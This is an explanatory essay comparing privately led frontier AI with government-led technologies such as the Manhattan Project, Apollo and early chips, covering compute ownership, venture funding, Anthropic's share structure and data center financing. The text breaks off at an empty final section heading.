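# Private leadership of AI compared with technologies led by governments

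## What it means for a government or a company to lead a technology

Private leadership of artificial intelligence (AI) means that companies do the most advanced work, with money from investors and customers, and that their managers decide what to build and who may use it. By contrast, governments paid for and directed the work on several earlier technologies of great military importance, including nuclear weapons, space launch and early electronic computers, though private contractors did much of the building. Writers on security policy have cited this difference to explain why the controls on nuclear weapons may fit AI badly.

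A technology is state-led when a government pays for its frontier work and directs it, no matter who builds it. It is firm-led when investors and customers pay for the frontier work and company managers direct it. Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian uses and military or harmful ones.

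### Five questions about leadership

"Leadership" of a technology covers several roles, and a government or company can hold some without the others. Most of the confusion in comparisons between AI and the atomic bomb comes from treating these roles as one. Five questions help separate them for any technology.

- **Who pays?** A government pays through an appropriation, a legislature's grant of public money for a stated purpose. A firm pays out of investment, loans and sales.
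- **Who owns** the product, and who owns the machines that make it?
- **Who decides** what to build, when to stop and who may have the result?
- **Who holds the knowledge?** With AI, much of it sits in the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Whoever holds the file can run the model.
- **Who bears the losses?** These include the money that a failed project wastes and the harm that a successful one does to outsiders.

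The F-35 fighter is a state-led technology by the definition above, although a private company, Lockheed Martin, builds it and keeps much of the knowledge about it, including technical data that the military wants for repairs. Congress appropriates the money for the American F-35s, the Pentagon decides how many to order, and the armed services own them. Who bears losses depends on the contract. Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays the contractor's costs and adds a fee, so taxpayers cover any overrun, whereas under a fixed-price contract the government pays an agreed sum and the contractor covers the rest.

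### Who makes the models and who owns the machines

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6%, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Companies and universities jointly produced five more, universities alone produced one, and other bodies produced two. OpenAI led with 19 models, ahead of Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11.

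The underlying list comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development. Its staff choose models by hand because they advanced the state of the art, are historically significant or are heavily cited, and Stanford HAI cautions that the list is not a census. Each model counts once, whatever its size or number of users. The list would miss a model that an intelligence agency trained in secret. Still, it would take a great many secret models to overturn a ratio of 87 to 8, and counts for other years also show firms ahead. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports 51 notable models from firms in 2023 and two from governments.

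Ownership of computing power is a second, and arguably better, measure, since it bears on who could build a frontier model as well as who has built one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles public data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. To be included, a system had to be on one campus, contain chips suited to training large AI models, and have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it first ran. The paper classes a system as private if a company owned it, public if a government body or a university did, and mixed if ownership was joint or if a private project drew more than 25% of its funding from a government.

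By that classification, the private share of total performance rose from just under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. The leading machine in 2019 was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had about 28,000 AI chips and hardware that cost about $200 million. By March 2025 the leading machine was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, which had 200,000 chips and hardware that cost an estimated $7 billion. The most expensive government machines that Pilz and colleagues found cost $600 million each.

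Governments kept expanding their computing power, but companies expanded theirs faster. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of public clusters grew 1.8 times a year, while that of private clusters grew 2.7 times a year. Pilz and colleagues attribute the gap to a change in what the machines are used for. Government supercomputers served many branches of science, whereas companies found in the early 2020s that large models could earn money, and the earnings and investment then increased each other.

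These shares are uncertain. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so a single large addition can change the totals. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Governments publish more about their computers than companies do, so most of the missing machines probably belong to companies, and the true private share may well be higher than 80%. Counting classified government systems would lower that share, but no one can tell by how much from public datasets.

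Within the private sector, a few firms own most of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They are known as hyperscalers, the industry's term for the few companies that own the largest data centers. Most hyperscalers also rent out computing power. The estimate counts chips from five makers (Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon) and draws on company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. It measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Peak speed is only a rough guide to how much useful work a chip does.

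"Owned" also has a loose meaning here. Epoch AI assigns chips to the company that appears to control them, even if outside investors share legal title or lenders hold the chips as collateral. Its category "China" covers companies based in mainland China and does not imply that the Chinese state owns the chips. Nvidia's term "sovereign AI" does not imply state ownership either. It refers to projects that governments outside the United States support in the national interest. These projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, and companies seem to own most of them.

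Above all, the ownership figures credit rented chips to the landlord. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and rent it from firms such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. To fill this gap, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates use instead of ownership for five leading developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Computing power in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
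|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

That comes to about 6.1 million. Stanford HAI puts the world's total at 17.1 million, so if the two counts are comparable, frontier developers used just over a third of it. The rest went to advertising systems, cloud customers, smaller AI firms and other uses.

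The five questions also have different answers within firm-led AI. At OpenAI, managers decide what to train and the staff hold the knowledge, but the machines belong to other companies, some of which compete with it. The phrase "companies control AI" therefore covers at least two groups of companies with different interests. The 71% figure is five firms' share of the hardware that runs both frontier AI and a great deal of ordinary computing, though people may read it as their share of frontier AI itself.

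### The claim of a break with the nuclear precedent

The best-known statement of the contrast with nuclear weapons is *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), by the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. They named three differences that matter for arms control (agreements between states to limit weapons or the means of making them). The first was that governments had led the development of nuclear technology, while entrepreneurs and companies were driving AI. The other two were AI's digital form and the speed of its progress. Kissinger and Allison wrote that scientists at Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and a few smaller firms were far ahead of any comparable effort in government. They argued that national interests were "certain to be underweighted" because these firms were locked in competition and would make their own tradeoffs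 between risk and reward.

Kissinger and Allison's claim is part description and part forecast. The figures above support the description well, on who pays, who decides and who holds the knowledge. The forecast needs more support. Kissinger and Allison give their reasoning only briefly, but presumably it is that a company that releases a model early keeps the profit, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people who are neither its owners nor its customers. That is a reason to expect companies to underweight national interests to some extent, but it doesn't make it certain. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, make the point more cautiously, writing only that companies "may undervalue" national interests.

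Kissinger and Allison's own essay also contains reasons for caution. Companies may make poor tradeoffs, but these have to be compared with the tradeoffs governments actually made. Kissinger and Allison credit the major AI companies with recognizing duties to the country and to humanity, and cite the safety pledge that seven of them made at the White House in July 2023. They also recall that when governments fully controlled nuclear technology, the United States and the Soviet Union built arsenals that together peaked at more than 60,000 weapons.

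It is also unclear how much private leadership contributes to the contrast between AI and nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero list it as one of ten differences, and put more weight on another. Nuclear technology is dual-use too, but a power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, so inspectors can watch for those activities. Klyman and Piliero see no such dividing line in AI, where a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help someone make a nerve agent. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which have countless uses outside the military. Perhaps private leadership follows from this generality. Only states bought atomic bombs, whereas anyone might pay for a general-purpose technology, and investors go where there are customers. If so, moving AI into government hands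 would change who makes the decisions, but would not make peaceful uses easier to separate from harmful ones.

Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) make a stronger version of the claim in *The AI power paradox*. They argue that technology companies now hold, within their own domains, the kind of power that once belonged only to states, and that governments which do not catch up soon may never do so. The chip trade is evidence against the broadest reading of that argument. The United States uses export controls, which prohibit sending certain goods, technology or information to foreigners without a government license. After Washington tightened these controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, official exports to China paused. Huawei then overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. No company chose that outcome, and it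 is not clear that Washington wanted it either, since it put a Chinese chipmaker ahead in its home market.

Companies lead AI today, but they paid for only part of the research it is built on. From the 1960s on, the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, funded much of the early American work on AI at universities such as MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The shift to industry is recent. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that academic institutions made about 65% of large machine-learning models in 2012 and 10% in 2023.

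Governments remain customers. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) puts the Chinese government's purchases of AI at $5.6 billion a year. In the United States, defense contractors have partnered with AI companies to build military applications on frontier models (Fujimoto and Benz). A large customer can ask for changes, but it directs the research only if the supplier depends on its orders, and the leading AI firms have many other buyers.

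China is the hardest country to classify as simply state-led or firm-led. Beraja and colleagues traced the investments of Chinese government venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies with public money and capital from state-owned firms and banks. Between 2000 and 2023, these funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI firms. Stanford HAI cites the figure to warn that counts of private investment probably understate what China spends on AI. A government agency usually runs the fund and can veto its investments, which gives the government a say in which firms get money but much less control than running a laboratory would. About 4,100 of the firms took money from both government and private funds, and the government fund invested first in about 70% of those cases.

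The $184 billion includes much that has nothing to do with frontier models, because the researchers identified AI firms by searching business registrations for keywords that included "big data", "robotics" and "automation" as well as "deep learning". About four-fifths of the transactions reached the firms indirectly, through other funds. Spread evenly, the total comes to roughly $19 million a firm over more than two decades, well under 1% of the cost of Colossus's hardware. China's state has made much more concentrated investments in the chips that models run on. Its national semiconductor fund began with 138.7 billion yuan (about $22 billion), and ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports further rounds of 204 billion yuan in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024.

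## How public money built the atomic bomb, space launch and early computers

In the United States, public money usually reaches a new technology through the same steps. The president and Congress agree on a goal, the president requests money in the budget, and Congress appropriates it. An agency then contracts with firms and universities, which do the work, bill the agency and deliver the results. Often the government is the only buyer, so the cost can't be compared with a market price.

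The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, went through all of these steps, though several took place in secret.

### How Congress paid for the bomb

The first public money for the atomic bomb was $6,000 in February 1940, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website. In October 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research, to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost. Roosevelt reserved the decision on whether to produce one, and in mid-1942 he approved full-scale production under the Army Corps of Engineers. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who writes the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, considers this the most important decision, because several countries had research programs during the war but only the United States moved on to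 production.

In December 1942, *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (Bush, 1942) estimated the cost of the whole program at about $400 million. The Army Corps of Engineers already had $85 million of this in its construction funds, and Bush asked Roosevelt to seek the other $315 million from Congress.

Congress funded the atomic bomb project, but very few members knew what the money was for. Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, counts seven congressional leaders who knew the secret. The War Department hid its requests under budget headings such as "Expediting Production", and the House leaders told a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question them. Pry uses this history to rebut the belief that Congress played no part in the project. Its leaders did consent, and General Leslie Groves, who ran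 the project, recalled that they heard about the costs, the schedule and the weapon's potential. But seven people who had agreed not to ask questions in public could hardly check how the Army spent the money.

Other members of Congress did try to investigate the project. Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated defense spending, began an inquiry but dropped it at the administration's request. In February 1945 Congressman Albert Engel threatened to demand an investigation. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, handled the project's finances. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), he recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of the spending on land, roads and housing, believing this would satisfy the congressman for the time being. Members of the appropriations subcommittee visited the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that spring. By then the Army had spent well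 over $1 billion.

Roosevelt could have stopped the Manhattan Project at any time, and the Army managed its cash in a way that made stopping practical. Kenneth Nichols, the officer who managed the plants and contracts under Groves, said in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview* that the project always held enough money to cover its commitments plus the cost of closing down, and never asked at the outset for enough to finish. Congress could have refused the money, but most members didn't know about the project. A contractor could turn down the work, but Groves would then have had to find another firm. Nichols doubted that anyone could secretly spend hundreds of millions of dollars in peacetime, and said "you should not be permitted to."

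### What a cost-plus contract does

The Army designed and built very little of the project itself. Groves chose the chemical company DuPont for the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the government's official account by the physicist Henry Smyth, sets out the terms. DuPont would design, build and run the plant, and the government would repay all its costs and pay it a fixed fee of one dollar. DuPont would get no patent rights, and it asked for the greatest possible protection against losses.

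DuPont itself chose the one-dollar fee because critics had called it a war profiteer for its gunpowder sales in the First World War, according to the Nuclear Museum, and it did not want to face that charge again. Contractors usually expect a real profit, so the DuPont contract is an extreme case of a cost-plus contract. Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example* quotes Groves's recollection that the Army paid DuPont its dollar soon after the war, before the contract had run its full term, and that government auditors made the company give back 33 cents.

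Such a contract moves the risk from the firm to the government. Suppose an agency and a firm expect a job to cost $100 million, but it costs $150 million. Under a fixed-price contract for $107 million, the firm loses $43 million. Under a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee of $7 million, the government pays $157 million and the firm still earns its $7 million. If the job costs only $80 million, the firm makes $27 million under the fixed-price contract and $7 million under the cost-plus contract. A firm with a fixed fee doesn't gain from an overrun, unlike one whose fee is a percentage of the costs, but it has no financial reason to keep costs down, which is why the auditors were there to watch the spending.

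Taxpayers carried the cost of an accident as well as the cost of failure. DuPont also wanted protection against claims for harm that the plant might do to other people. Bush's report of December 1942 recommended that the government cover contractors against any loss or damage connected with the work, including deaths, and take over their defense in court. The report cited a very slight chance of an accident that would destroy all life over a large area, and the possibility that people would bring claims many years later that would be hard to disprove.

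In return, the government got speed, because a cost-plus contract lets a firm start work on a plant that nobody has designed and that it couldn't sensibly quote a price for. DuPont began on a letter of intent, and the Army repaid the salaries of DuPont's staff while the two sides negotiated. At the time, the only working reactor had run at 0.2 kilowatts, and chemists had studied plutonium in amounts of half a milligram. Hanford needed reactors many thousands of times as powerful and a chemical plant to separate plutonium by the gram. Smyth wrote that in peacetime "no engineer or scientist in his right mind" would attempt such a jump in one step. DuPont had to design and build the Hanford reactors without much guidance from the pilot plant in Tennessee, because waiting for its results would have taken too long.

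The Army could also pay for several methods at once. Bush's committee had hoped to narrow four ways of making bomb material down to one or two, but decided it was unsafe to pursue fewer than three. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* reports that by the end of 1945 the Army had spent $512 million on one uranium plant at Oak Ridge, $478 million on a second that used a different process, and $390 million on Hanford. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, accounted for $74 million, about 4% of the project's total.

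When the Army knew exactly what it wanted, it had contractors compete instead. Nichols put the houses at Oak Ridge out to bid a thousand at a time, with six to eight bidders for each batch. The common types cost about $7,000 each.

### Over budget and nearly on time

Bush's report gave a "good chance" that bomb production would start by the end of June 1945. The first test took place on July 16, and the Army dropped two bombs on Japan in August. But spending reached $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, nearly five times the report's estimate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) gives a total of $2.2 billion through 1946, against an original estimate of about $148 million.

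The overrun and the speed both had other possible causes, so neither can safely be attributed to the contracts. Bush had warned that many factors were completely unknown and that no one could estimate the cost even approximately. The physicists had also just raised their estimate of the material needed for each bomb from 5–10 kilograms to 15–25, which called for larger plants. On speed, the project had first priority for scarce materials and labor, and Bush wrote that without it the delays might make the bomb useless for the war. Cost-plus contracts made it possible to start early and keep going, and probably weakened the pressure to economize, but their effect can't be measured because there was no fixed-price version of the project to compare.

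According to the Congressional Research Service, the Manhattan Project took about 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of national output in its peak year. The Service gives that year as 1946, which can't be right for money spent, because spending was $939 million in 1944 and $281 million in 1946. Those totals come from the official history's monthly figures, which a reader posted in a comment on *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013).

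Contractors on the atomic bomb project employed 125,310 people at the peak in mid-1944, less than two years after the Army took charge. Many more worked on it at some point, since about a fifth of the construction workers at Hanford left every month. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the bomb up to August 1945, though this figure depends on assuming that turnover averaged 17% a month.

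These contractors made real decisions. The physicists in Chicago had planned to cool the Hanford reactors with helium, but DuPont studied the problem and changed to water. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee Eastman trained young women, most of whom had not finished high school, to run the electromagnetic plant. Nichols found that they produced more than the physicists with doctorates who had started up the same equipment. DuPont also wanted proof that the Army officers signing its contracts had the authority to do so. This led the Army to find in 1944 that the officers did not have enough authority, and Patterson granted them what they lacked, backdated to September 1942.

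Even so, the project was state-led. The government chose the goal, the scale and the sites, paid for everything, owned the plants and took the bombs. DuPont had learned a great deal by the end, but it had no patents and no other customer. After the war, a new Atomic Energy Commission took over the plants and held a monopoly on nuclear technology until 1954 (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986, *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*).

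### Apollo and the end of a single customer's demand

Apollo, the program that landed astronauts on the Moon, followed the same pattern, but in public. President John F. Kennedy set the goal in May 1961, a few weeks after the Soviet Union put the first human in space. Congress voted the money every year, and the space agency NASA ran the program. Firms built nearly all of the hardware, including North American Aviation's command module and Grumman's lunar module. According to *Budget of NASA*, the agency had more than 34,000 employees at the height of the work, and its contractors in industry and universities supplied another 375,000 people, about eleven for each NASA employee.

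Estimates of Apollo's cost depend on what is counted. The Congressional Research Service uses NASA's figure of $19.4 billion for 1960–1973, including $6.4 billion for the Saturn V rockets. NASA told Congress in 1973 that the total was $25.4 billion. Casey Dreier, who rebuilt the accounts for the Planetary Society from old budget requests, puts the whole lunar effort at $28.0 billion, including the earlier Gemini flights. At its peak in 1966, Apollo took 2.2% of federal spending, more than twice the Manhattan Project's share. The two programs took the same share of national output, 0.4%, because federal spending was a much larger part of the economy during the war.

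Apollo's budget peaked three years before the first Moon landing in July 1969, and the last landing was in December 1972. Some of the decline was natural, since a program spends the most while it is solving problems and building factories. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* argues that generous early funding kept Apollo on schedule, and that most later NASA programs ran late because they lacked it. The Society campaigns for space exploration and has an interest in that conclusion, but the Manhattan Project's record is consistent with it.

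The Congressional Research Service found that funding for both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program rose rapidly and then fell rapidly. Both programs made things that only the government wanted. When the government wanted no more Moon landings, Grumman had no other buyer for its lunar modules. Computers had other possible buyers, and they developed differently.

### Computers and the first market for chips

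The first large electronic computers were as much government projects as the bomb was. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC for the US Army in the 1940s to calculate the paths of artillery shells. *The Biggest Scientific Breakthroughs Funded by the U.S. Government* (24/7 Wall St., 2024) puts the price the Army paid at about $500,000. ENIAC's two chief designers then left to start a company that sold computers. In the 1950s the Air Force paid for SAGE, a network of radars and computers that tracked aircraft approaching North America. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed the system, and IBM manufactured its computers and later used the experience to build an airline reservation system. In both cases the military chose the task and received the machine, and the people who built it used what they had learned to serve other customers.

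The role of public money is harder to judge for the integrated circuit, or chip, which puts many electronic components on one piece of material. In *Anteing Up*, a RAND Corporation paper, Slomovic (1988) describes how the armed services spent the 1950s trying to shrink electronics. The Army alone put $26 million into one approach, mainly at the company RCA. The chip came from outside these programs. Jack Kilby built the first one at Texas Instruments in 1958 without government funding, though he knew of the government's interest. Robert Noyce at Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to manufacture chips in quantity. Private customers were doubtful. IBM, then the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided against using chips in its new line of computers.

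Two government purchases brought chips into mass production. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype of Apollo's guidance computer would use them, and the Air Force soon did the same for its Minuteman II nuclear missile. Slomovic describes both as risky choices of a fairly new technology. History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* reproduces figures for total sales and for sales to the government, and subtracting one from the other gives the sales to everyone else:

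| Year | Chip sales to the government ($ million) | Chip sales to all other buyers ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

The government's chip purchases rose every year, but other buyers' purchases rose faster, from almost nothing in 1963 to $197 million in 1968. Large government orders had let manufacturers lower their costs and show that chips were reliable, and commercial buyers entered the market as prices fell. A start-up called Scientific Data Systems shipped the first commercial computer with chips in 1964, and IBM followed in 1969. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) repeats a claim that NASA alone bought 60% of American chips by the mid-1960s. That could be true of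 1964 or 1965 but not of 1966, when the whole government bought only 53%.

Early chips were not a state-led technology by the definition used here, even in 1962, when the government bought every one. Firms chose the design and paid for most of the research. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, Noyce wrote that an initial $2 million from the government had grown into about $100 million of research and development, much of it company money. Noyce was a Fairchild executive and his figures are round, but even if they are somewhat inaccurate, the government's main contribution was its orders, which mattered a great deal. Chips would probably have reached the market without them, since computer makers also needed smaller and more reliable parts, but IBM's refusal suggests that they would have taken longer.

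A government that leads only as a customer can lose its influence when other customers arrive. The US government's share of all semiconductor sales, which include single transistors as well as chips, fell from 48% in 1960 to 6% in 1973. According to Slomovic, manufacturers then grew reluctant to serve the military because it wanted chips that could withstand extreme temperatures and radiation, required special reliability testing, and expected suppliers to keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service. Its orders were also harder to predict than commercial buyers' orders. By 1979 the Pentagon was having trouble getting the most advanced chips for its weapons, so it started a research program to have firms develop them. The program grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion by 1988.

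## How investors pay for frontier AI

A company that trains frontier models has no government budget to fund it, so it sells shares or borrows. Shareholders own part of the company and split whatever profit remains after it has paid everyone else, which may be nothing. Most shares also carry votes for the board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive. Lenders have a right to fixed payments ahead of the shareholders. They don't vote, but they can write conditions into the loan. AI companies also sign long leases for chips and buildings, which commit them to fixed payments much as a loan does.

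### Venture rounds and money from suppliers

A young company usually sells shares privately, in rounds, and each round sets a price for the whole company. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026): $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investment company SoftBank. The round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, so the three investors were buying about 13% of the company.

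By November OpenAI was raising money again, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had first sought $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026). The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) reported that the round could reach $20 billion. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited a November 12 CNBC report that the company had raised $15 billion. At a $1.25 trillion valuation, $20 billion would buy less than 2% of OpenAI.

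Private investors often negotiate for a seat on the board, but even a very large investment may buy only one. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, its outside investors mostly held preferred stock, whose holders are typically repaid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or closes. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the holders of voting preferred stock elected one of seven directors. If the board issued certain kinds of new stock without that director's approval, provisions protecting the investors' percentage ownership took effect.

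Many of the largest investors are also suppliers. Amazon and Nvidia sell OpenAI computing capacity and chips, so some of the money they invest comes back to them as sales. Suppliers can also attach commercial conditions to their investments. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock in stages, as Anthropic received and deployed its chips. Google promised Anthropic a further $20 billion, also subject to conditions. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) points out that such contracts give suppliers rights beyond those that come with their shares, though no one has shown that a supplier used them to pressure Anthropic.

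An AI company may even rent computing power from a competitor. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data center and part of the second for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). In a separate private sale at the same price, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought another $26 billion of stock. The existing shareholders received about $2 billion of the combined total, and Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees.

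Some of this money had already been promised. Google's purchase of about $10 billion and AMD's of $2.5 billion counted toward their earlier promises. Anthropic got that cash sooner and without the conditions attached to those promises, but it can draw $12.5 billion less later.

The buyers got a claim on future profits and almost no control. Anthropic has five classes of stock, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with regulators before the sale, describes:

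| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote, all together | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
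| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote elects Anthropic's other three directors, and the founders can win it without anyone else's support. If a majority of the founders can't agree, their share votes the same way as the public's shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders' share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owns 13.4%, both in non-voting shares.

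Founder control is common in the technology industry. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. A separate body that elects most of the board is much rarer.

Anthropic's managers are less free than these votes suggest, because they have already promised most of the money. Zinner reports contractual commitments of about $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. The payments due in those twelve months are therefore about equal to a year's revenue at the current rate, and Anthropic must also pay its staff. It had $131 billion on hand before the share sale, according to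 Mowshowitz, so it is in no immediate danger. But it can meet the full $900 billion only if its revenue grows a great deal or investors keep paying.

### What a trust or a foundation can block

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company materially affects and against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose, as stated in its filing, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

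In practice, the law mainly protects directors who turn down a profit. If they delay a model because they think it dangerous, shareholders will find it hard to win a lawsuit over the lost earnings. But the law doesn't require them to delay it, since directors decide how to weigh the three interests. Only shareholders, not members of the public harmed by a model, can sue to enforce the duty to balance those interests.

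Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more practical power. Its trustees elect four of the company's seven directors, so they could install a board that would replace the chief executive or hold back a model. The trustees choose their own successors and have no financial stake in the company. One of the five trustee positions was vacant at the time of the sale.

The trust's founding documents also let a large enough majority of stockholders overrule it, and the majority needed would grow over time, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by lawyers who helped design the trust. The Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter see this as an advantage. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that trustees who can lose their positions will back off if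 investors strongly object. That makes the trust more acceptable to investors, but weakest when a safety decision would cost them the most.

The share sale may have changed who can overrule the trustees. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule them. If that is right, the people the trust oversees are also the main check on it, and outside investors matter less than Fried and Reiter assumed when they wrote. The trust agreement was not public as of early October 2026, according to loops.

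The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has stronger formal powers. It appoints every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions. However, nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so the people vetoing a decision would largely be the people who made it.

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the board reinstated him within days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The board had all the legal power it needed, but it couldn't run the company without its staff. A trust or foundation can stop a release or remove a manager, but it can't make employees stay, cancel a lease the company has signed, or raise the money for the next model.

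### What a one-gigawatt campus costs

Most of the money goes into data centers and the chips inside them. *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper by the Columbia Business School economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) for a Brookings conference in September, is the most thorough account of how companies finance them. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh reports projections of more than $800 billion for 2026. That would exceed the five companies' combined operating cash flow (the cash their businesses bring in) for the first time, so they also need outside funding.

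Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a campus drawing one gigawatt of power would cost about $41 billion. The estimate is based on multiplying the costs of a 200-megawatt campus by five, which gives about $28 billion for chips and other computing equipment, $11 billion for the buildings, and $2 billion for substations and other power infrastructure. If it ran constantly, the campus would use as much electricity as 850,000 average American homes.

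In a March draft of the paper, Van Nieuwerburgh explains that hyperscalers mostly buy the computing equipment with their own money, while developers, infrastructure funds and property companies put up equity for many of the buildings and borrow 70–80% of the cost. On $13 billion of buildings and power infrastructure, that means $9–10 billion of debt and $3–4 billion of equity. For the whole campus, including the chips, the draft's industry-wide split of 60% equity and 40% debt would give about $16 billion of debt. Around $11 billion of that would be private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks. These figures are based on averages, so an actual campus could differ.

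A hyperscaler then leases the finished buildings and may rent out the computing power to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The hyperscaler matters to lenders because neither AI company had a public credit rating, and Van Nieuwerburgh judges that they couldn't have supported such large loans on their own.

Lenders get more detailed rights than most shareholders do, but those rights cover the data center rather than the AI. *Hyperscaler Data Centers* (2025), a guide by the law firm Skadden, lists the protections a lender may demand on one type of data center loan, including control over the project's bank accounts, limits on payments to its owners and a right to refuse major changes to its contracts. None of these lets a lender decide what an AI company trains or whether it releases a model, though a lender could cause trouble for a company that stopped paying rent.

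### Who loses if demand falls short

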